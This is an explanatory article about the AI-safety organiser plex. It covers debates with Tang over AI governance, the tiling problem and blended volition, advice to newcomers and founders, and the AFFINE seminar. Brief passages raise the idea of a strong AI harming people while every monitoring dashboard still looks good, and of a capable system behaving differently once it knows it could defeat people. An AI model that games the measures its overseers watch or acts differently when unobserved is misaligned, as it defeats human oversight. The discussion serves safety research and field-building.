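Tang was right that a ban can come before the alternatives are ready. But plex had two other objections that the Freon example does not address. They knew of no technology with anything like AI's economic and strategic importance that the world had held back. Boundedness is also a matter of degree, so a company can move gradually towards stronger, less limited systems, and plex thinks such moves are much easier to hide than to detect. Scientists can measure a banned gas in the atmosphere, but nobody has a comparable test for how bounded a company's AI is.

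For this problem Tang favoured d/acc, the idea of speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers. Communities with strong defences would set the norm first, and the larger players would then hold everyone else to it. plex doubted that outsiders could tell who was breaking it.

plex's worry about AI building its own successors applies even to a company that means well. Engineers who use "Claude 7 to build Claude 8", to take plex's example, might accidentally remove some of what made Claude 7 friendly. Researchers call this the tiling problem: each version of a system has to pass on its good properties to the next. A small loss might go unnoticed for several generations, by which time the systems would be much harder to correct. plex believes that avoiding this takes a general theory of which properties survive each step.

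Seth Herd, who writes about alignment on LessWrong, had challenged a similar claim from plex that spring. Herd had described agents that keep learning, and plex called such learning one of the main reasons most current alignment work would fail. Herd agreed that current methods leave a gap but pointed out that these agents would still have a language model at their core, so aligning that model would remain important. The most convincing disaster stories Herd knew of, including the scenario *AI 2027*, were about companies that hardly tried to align their systems. Herd's reply counts against treating today's research as worthless for later systems, though it does not remove the tiling problem.

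### Local values and blended volition

Tang also suggested that communities could stop AI from drifting away from what people want by making their wishes impossible to miss. Local dashboards could show, for instance, how much polarisation a system was causing each minute. plex thought good dashboards could keep more capable systems safe for a while, but perhaps not for long if capabilities were growing exponentially. They cited Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people or machines aim at it directly. A strong enough AI could harm people in ways nobody had thought to measure while every dashboard still looked good.

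plex concluded that a lasting solution would need something closer to solved moral philosophy. Tang thought this was fairly easy on a small enough scale, because a community only has to work out how to look after its own members and relationships. Larger groups could then settle what the small ones could not, without any authority at the very top. plex found this plausible for each community but worried about the whole, since every local decision might look good while together they led somewhere terrible, as a cancer grows out of cells that each seem to be doing well.

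Tang proposed combining people's wishes through Coherent Blended Volition, an idea that AI researcher Ben Goertzel put forward in 2012 as an alternative to Coherent Extrapolated Volition. Under Coherent Extrapolated Volition, an AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Tang considered such extrapolation very difficult, with almost no room for error. With blending, people would keep their different preferences and look for an arrangement they could all live with, getting better at this over time. Tang has elsewhere proposed a "civic gym" in which AI agents and people would learn alongside each other in the same way.

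plex asked whether someone alive today would be horrified by a description of the world after 200 years of this. Tang replied that people from 200 years ago would have the same trouble with our world. plex thought they would merely be confused, whereas blending without firm protection for individuals could lead to something much more alien. Tang said that blending was not averaging and that each person's preferences would remain their own. plex agreed that this sounded good but did not see what would keep it that way, and after the call they still wanted to check whether their fear was justified. Neither of them described a mechanism that would settle the question.

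### Stopping, and speaking the same language

They came closest to agreement when plex suggested that blended volition might be a way to reach a solution rather than the solution itself. Tang said that a well-coordinated humanity would stop if it found that it could not safely take the next step in AI. plex called this a win condition, though a very ambitious one. Tang wanted to build support for it by offering benefits along the way, such as less polarisation. Otherwise it would resemble a proposal to reinforce cockpit doors before September 11th, expensive and with no visible benefit if it worked.

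plex still expected that people would need a theory of alignment that holds at any level of capability before they built strong AI agents. But they ranked Tang's work on coordination among the most useful approaches they had seen, because it could help people find that theory or a way to manage without it. plex also wanted Tang's methods to help the public decide what future it would like, and had already funded a friend's series of interviews on the subject.

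The other use plex saw for these methods was within the alignment field. They said that even a few alignment researchers will hold many different opinions, and will also disagree about definitions and which concepts to use. plex blamed these disagreements for wasted effort and infighting. In some disputes, one person is convinced that a plan would end the world and another that the world will end without it. The cause may be a point of mathematics or philosophy that only a handful of people understand.

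In most sciences an experiment could eventually settle such a dispute, but nobody can safely build a superhuman AI to test a plan for controlling it. Tang had hopes for a simulator called Metta, in which one group of agents tries to turn everything into paperclips and another tries to stop it. plex agreed that small experiments were useful, but warned that a highly capable system might behave differently if it knew it could defeat people. Tang thought that experiments could at least give researchers a shared vocabulary, and compared this to translating between people who talk about "climate justice" and people who talk about "creation care".

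This problem limits plex's own field-building projects. When researchers use a term in incompatible ways, the editors of AISafety.info must either choose one meaning or explain the dispute to newcomers. The map on AISafety.com can show that two groups both do empirical research, but not whether they mean the same thing by alignment. More courses and introductions will bring in more people, who may then learn different vocabularies from different mentors. plex suggested that Tang talk to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which plex thinks understands the technical problem unusually well but is not very good at explaining parts of it.

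## plex's advice on joining the field and starting projects, 2025 to 2026

plex would like newcomers to form their own view of the problem before trusting anyone else's. In early 2025 a LessWrong user posted *I make several million dollars per year and have hundreds of thousands*, asking how to use money and a large audience to reduce existential risk. The user described earning several hundred thousand dollars a month, having about $2 million in hand, and being followed mostly by people who run small and medium-sized businesses.

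plex advised the user to learn the technical problem first, and then work out who the main actors are and how each is responding to it. They put the technical side first because what governance needs to achieve depends on it. They also warned that many people who work on AI safety full-time don't understand it deeply, so a newcomer should take care not to be swept along by them. plex recommended an online course on the theory of goal-directed systems and the Sequences, a long series of essays on clear thinking that shaped LessWrong. The user should chew on the ideas until they could explain them to almost anyone.

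plex pointed out that someone with independent wealth can follow their own judgement without keeping a grantmaker happy, and that on this income the user could become one of the field's top handful of grantmakers. Others were more cautious about giving. A member of the Long-Term Future Fund suggested picking one or two organisations, asking in public for criticism of them, and repeating this until something good turned up. An employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought that many activities in the field probably do the opposite of what their organisers intend, and that plenty of people would take the money and tell the user it was doing good.

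Both replies support plex's advice to learn before spending. But the audience was probably rarer than the money, and the fund member suggested a more immediate way to use it. A successful business person could write one essay, under their real name, saying that they were worried about AI.

plex thinks donors with much less money have an advantage of their own. In a comment on the EA Forum, plex argued that small donors can think much harder about each dollar than a large fund can, and that fewer people tailor their pitches to them. They can therefore back someone they know whose project is still too early or too speculative for a grantmaker. This is plausible when the donor understands the work. It also favours people with well-off friends, and a donor who knows an applicant may be too generous as well as better informed.

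### Working before anyone hires you

plex's dislike of waiting for approval came up again in November 2025, in *Stop Applying And Get To Work*. Podcasts credit the post to plex alone, but the first-person story in it is Pauliina's. Pauliina began moving into AI safety full-time in March 2025 and spent about seven months mainly applying for jobs and fellowships. plex encouraged the post after a conversation with Pauliina, improved it a little and added a note at the end.

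Pauliina argues that the number of applicants has grown so fast that beginners can hardly get entry-level positions. People who keep applying get better at looking competent, but not necessarily at the work. This is especially wasteful for anyone who expects dangerous AI within a few years. Pauliina suggests choosing the danger you would most like to reduce and up to three promising ways to reduce it, then finding out who is working on them and offering those people specific help. The offer should be brief and already thought through, and can be as modest as fixing mistakes on an organisation's website.

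Pauliina addresses the advice to people who have short timelines, have struggled to find a position, can motivate themselves and have enough money to fall back on. According to a footnote, they also need some understanding of the field. This requirement belongs with the main conditions, because someone without that understanding can't tell which offers of help are worth making.

In the closing note, plex says that when hiring, they would much rather take on someone who has spent a few months trying to build useful things, even if nothing came of them, than someone who has spent that time on applications. Their example is Robertson, who was a competent volunteer before he took over Alignment Ecosystem Development, and who plex thinks has improved it much more than they would have. The example shows that this route can work, but plex picked it because it went well, and it doesn't show how many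 capable volunteers never get such an offer.

plex also prefers colleagues who have practised working out for themselves what would help, and ends the note with "Deference is the mind-killer."

Many of the comments were about money. One person had seen people feel pressured to leave jobs or degrees when leaving would have put their families in financial trouble. Another recommended having at least six months' more savings than you plan to use, and advised against doing this as a first job. Several suggested starting with a few hours a week alongside paid work. One of them had organised mentoring programmes and led an AI Safety Camp project this way, but still applied for suitable roles, because a paid job would allow 40 hours a week on AI safety. A defender of the post replied that it was for people who had slack but felt they needed permission, which is a fair reading of the text but not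 of the title.

It is less clear whether volunteering leads to paid work. Pauliina assumes that organisations are more likely to hire or fund someone who has already done great work for them. This is probably true for any one volunteer, but if the number of paid positions stays the same, volunteering mostly changes who gets them. One commenter said there wasn't enough money for more positions, while others thought experienced mentors were scarcer than money. If thousands of people took the advice, their offers would go to the same few busy people. For now, contacting people directly is probably less competitive than applying to fellowships. A commenter who recommended it put one fellowship's acceptance rate below 2 per cent, but also expected most cold emails to fail.

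When someone proposed that rejection emails link to the post, another reader thought applicants might take this to mean they should do the work for free.

Another objection was that untrained people can do damage, particularly in policy work. Pauliina had by then decided that an international treaty was the best way to reduce the risk, and admitted that they might be "like a chimp with a hammer". Their precautions were to learn from others, get feedback quickly and avoid costly ventures of their own. They also counted on well-informed people to tell them if they were doing harm, and would carry on until somebody did, though this only works if somebody can see the harm.

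### Adoption and effectiveness

Harm that nobody notices is a central worry of a series that Luc Brinkman and plex began on LessWrong in March 2026. Brinkman runs Lens Academy, which teaches courses on the risks of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The opening post describes four ways in which an AI safety project is likely to fail:

- Nobody starts it, often because people assume that somebody must already be doing such an obvious thing.
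- It gets stuck. A tool has 12 users after six months, and its makers keep adding features in the hope that this will change.
- Its founders assume that anything in AI safety must be valuable, and settle for a project that does a tenth of the good they could be doing.
- It attracts users, citations or participants but does nothing to reduce existential risk, and nobody finds out because nobody is tracking the right thing.

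Brinkman and plex sum up what a project needs in a formula:

Impact = Adoption × Effectiveness

Adoption is how much people use or engage with what the project produces. Effectiveness is the impact of each unit of adoption, so the formula is true by definition. It can't be used to measure how effective a project is, but it shows why a growing number of users isn't enough.

The projects in this table are invented, and it measures impact in hours of useful alignment research gained or lost.

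| Invented project | Adoption | Effectiveness | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular video series | 10,000 viewers | +0.05 hours each | +500 hours |
| Small workshop | 20 researchers | +50 hours each | +1,000 hours |
| Research tool | 500 users | −3 hours each | −1,500 hours |

The workshop does twice as much good as the videos with a five-hundredth of the audience. The tool saves each user two hours of alignment research, but it also speeds up work on more powerful models, which does as much damage as losing five hours, for a net loss of three hours per user. Doubling the number of users would double the total loss to 3,000 hours. In real projects, later users may differ from the first ones, so effectiveness can change as a project grows.

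Brinkman was the main author of the second post, *Startup lessons for AI Safety*, which is about adoption. It advises founders to build something rough, show it to users and drop bad ideas quickly. It also advises them to choose a problem before a solution, because even completely solving a problem that causes 3 per cent of existential risk would reduce that risk by only 3 per cent. Solving a tenth of a problem that causes 40 per cent would therefore do more good. The reasoning also holds for rough guesses, though nobody can divide up existential risk this precisely.

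The post's examples of projects that people adopt but that do no good include fellowships that train people for jobs that don't exist, which is close to what Pauliina had run into. Quick testing does little to catch such failures. A founder can learn within weeks whether users like a tool, but nobody will know whether it made extinction less likely until it is too late to act on that knowledge.

Brinkman and plex also expect impact to follow something like a power law, with a small number of projects producing most of it. They infer this from startups and from nonprofits working on other causes. The analogy is reasonable, but AI safety has no record of measured results to check it against. If they are right, a typical project would achieve little or nothing, and founders would have good reason to aim for the rare exceptions. But they also warn in the opening post that very good and very bad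 projects can look much alike at the start. They promised to discuss this in the third post but did not.

Brinkman and plex offer a psychological explanation for why founders miss the danger. People who badly want to avoid contributing to human extinction may find the possibility so frightening that they decide their work is good without checking, which leaves them unable to prevent the harm it might do. Brinkman and plex suggest picturing the bad outcome and dealing with the feelings it brings up before judging how likely it is. They say the series is based on about 80 hours of reading, thinking and writing, and 30 conversations with experts and peers. They did no quantitative study, and they invite disagreement.

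### Hidden failure

The third post, *Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk*, appeared on the EA Forum in June 2026. A LessWrong commenter called Brinkman "one of the post authors", so he had at least one co-author. This was probably plex, who wrote the opening post with him, but there isn't enough evidence to attribute the third post's arguments to plex.

Its subject is "hidden failure", in which a project does no good, or does harm, without the people running it realising. They may have chosen the wrong problem or solution, or done the work badly. Low adoption is fairly easy to spot, but low effectiveness isn't, and a founder's friends may all admire a project that is making things worse. One example is interpretability research that is technically new but doesn't help, which closely resembles plex's own complaint about that field.

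The post opens with the claim that Holden Karnofsky, who has worked on AI safety for many years, sees a 49 per cent chance that his actions are making things worse. This paraphrases a podcast passage, given in a footnote, in which Karnofsky said the odds of doing good were probably worse than 51 to 49, but also that he was excited to work on AI safety and thought it had high impact. One commenter asked how anybody should act if the long-term effects of their work are this hard to predict.

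Another reader questioned the post's claim that having impact is harder than making a profit. Companies can learn from their sales whether they are succeeding, which AI safety projects can't do, but they face far more competitors. Brinkman agreed that having fewer competitors was one advantage for nonprofits.

This advice is in tension with *Stop Applying And Get To Work*, in which plex helped tell people that they need no permission to start. Four months later, plex co-wrote a warning that well-meant projects might help to kill everyone. The third post partly answers this by arguing that imperfect predictions are still worth making, because experienced people can often name specific reasons why a project is unlikely to help. The field also has no agreed method for finding out what works, so people have to think harder about impact themselves, but not so hard that they never act. The second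 post adds that different people need different advice. Talkers should start building, engineers should release what they have built, and entrepreneurs who already release things should stop and work out how their project would reduce the risk.

This works well for small, reversible jobs. Someone who corrects an organisation's website can learn about the field as they go, and the organisation can undo a bad edit. A lobbying campaign or a popular research tool is much harder to undo, and its founder needs the understanding that plex asked of the wealthy newcomer.

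Brinkman and plex also name the unilateralist's curse as a danger that careful individual thinking doesn't remove. If ten people separately consider the same harmful project, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it good, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 65 per cent. The usual protection is to give weight to the others' judgement, which is hard to combine with a strong dislike of deference. Founders could still ask others for their reasons and weigh those themselves. Brinkman and plex promised to address the problem in the last of five posts, but by early December 2026 Brinkman's LessWrong page listed only the first three.

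### AFFINE

plex includes the website of AFFINE, a month-long seminar on aligning superintelligence, in a list of what their self-funded work has produced. Their part in it seems to have been small, or at least informal. A funding request from AFFINE names Mateusz Bagiński as its creator, and the organisers' account of the first seminar thanks plex under "Misc".

That seminar ran from 28 April to 28 May 2026 at Hostačov, near Prague, with free food and lodging for 30 participants. So many people applied that the organisers added an online version, which Bagiński and Roberts announced in *Applications open for the Online wing of the AFFINE Superintelligence Alignment Seminar*. A reader with some background in data science commented under AFFINE's *Superintelligence Alignment Seminar (1 month focused upskilling)* that the organisers had already turned them down. They had read a lot about alignment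 but had no other experience, and had expected a course that started from zero.

Participants learned a topic by reading and talking about it, then teaching it to someone else. An app let them list the topics they were willing to explain. Mentors also gave talks and advice, but AFFINE thinks there are too few good mentors for everyone to learn that way.

The organisers did not want research results. They believe the field still lacks the concepts to state its main problem properly, and that programmes which demand output within months push people towards easier questions. They also expect AI to keep improving fastest at well-defined problems with easily checked answers, which would leave people to find the right questions. At first the participants didn't believe that nobody would judge their output, and tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. The organisers eventually fixed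 this by telling them the goal directly.

Some participants worked in governance or public communication, or wanted to. The organisers first saw this as a flaw in a theory seminar, but changed their minds when these participants said the seminar had been more useful than events about governance. This fits plex's advice to learn the technical problem first.

A month after the seminar, participants rated how strongly they would recommend it at 9.1 out of 10 on average, and its effect on their understanding of alignment at 8.6. The organisers warned against taking the numbers too seriously. Failure would be very hard to detect in a programme like this, because participants could give the same scores to a month that improved their thinking as to one that only felt profound. A second seminar is due in January.

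plex's clearest contribution to AFFINE is a piece of software. They maintain a tool with which applicants draw a graph of how much good their project would do at different levels of funding, and the organisers used it in Manifund's *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment*. They estimated that $130,000 would achieve 9 per cent of the full plan's value, and that $180,000, enough to hold the seminar, would achieve 44 per cent. A minimal fellowship would bring this to 70 per cent at $240,000, and the last 30 points would cost almost $1.4 million more.

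By these figures, a dollar that helped the project get from $130,000 to $180,000 did about 30 times as much good as one given after $240,000. A small donor could use such a graph to see when a modest gift might determine whether a project goes ahead. But the applicants draw the curve themselves, and they have a reason to put the steepest part just below the amount they hope to raise.
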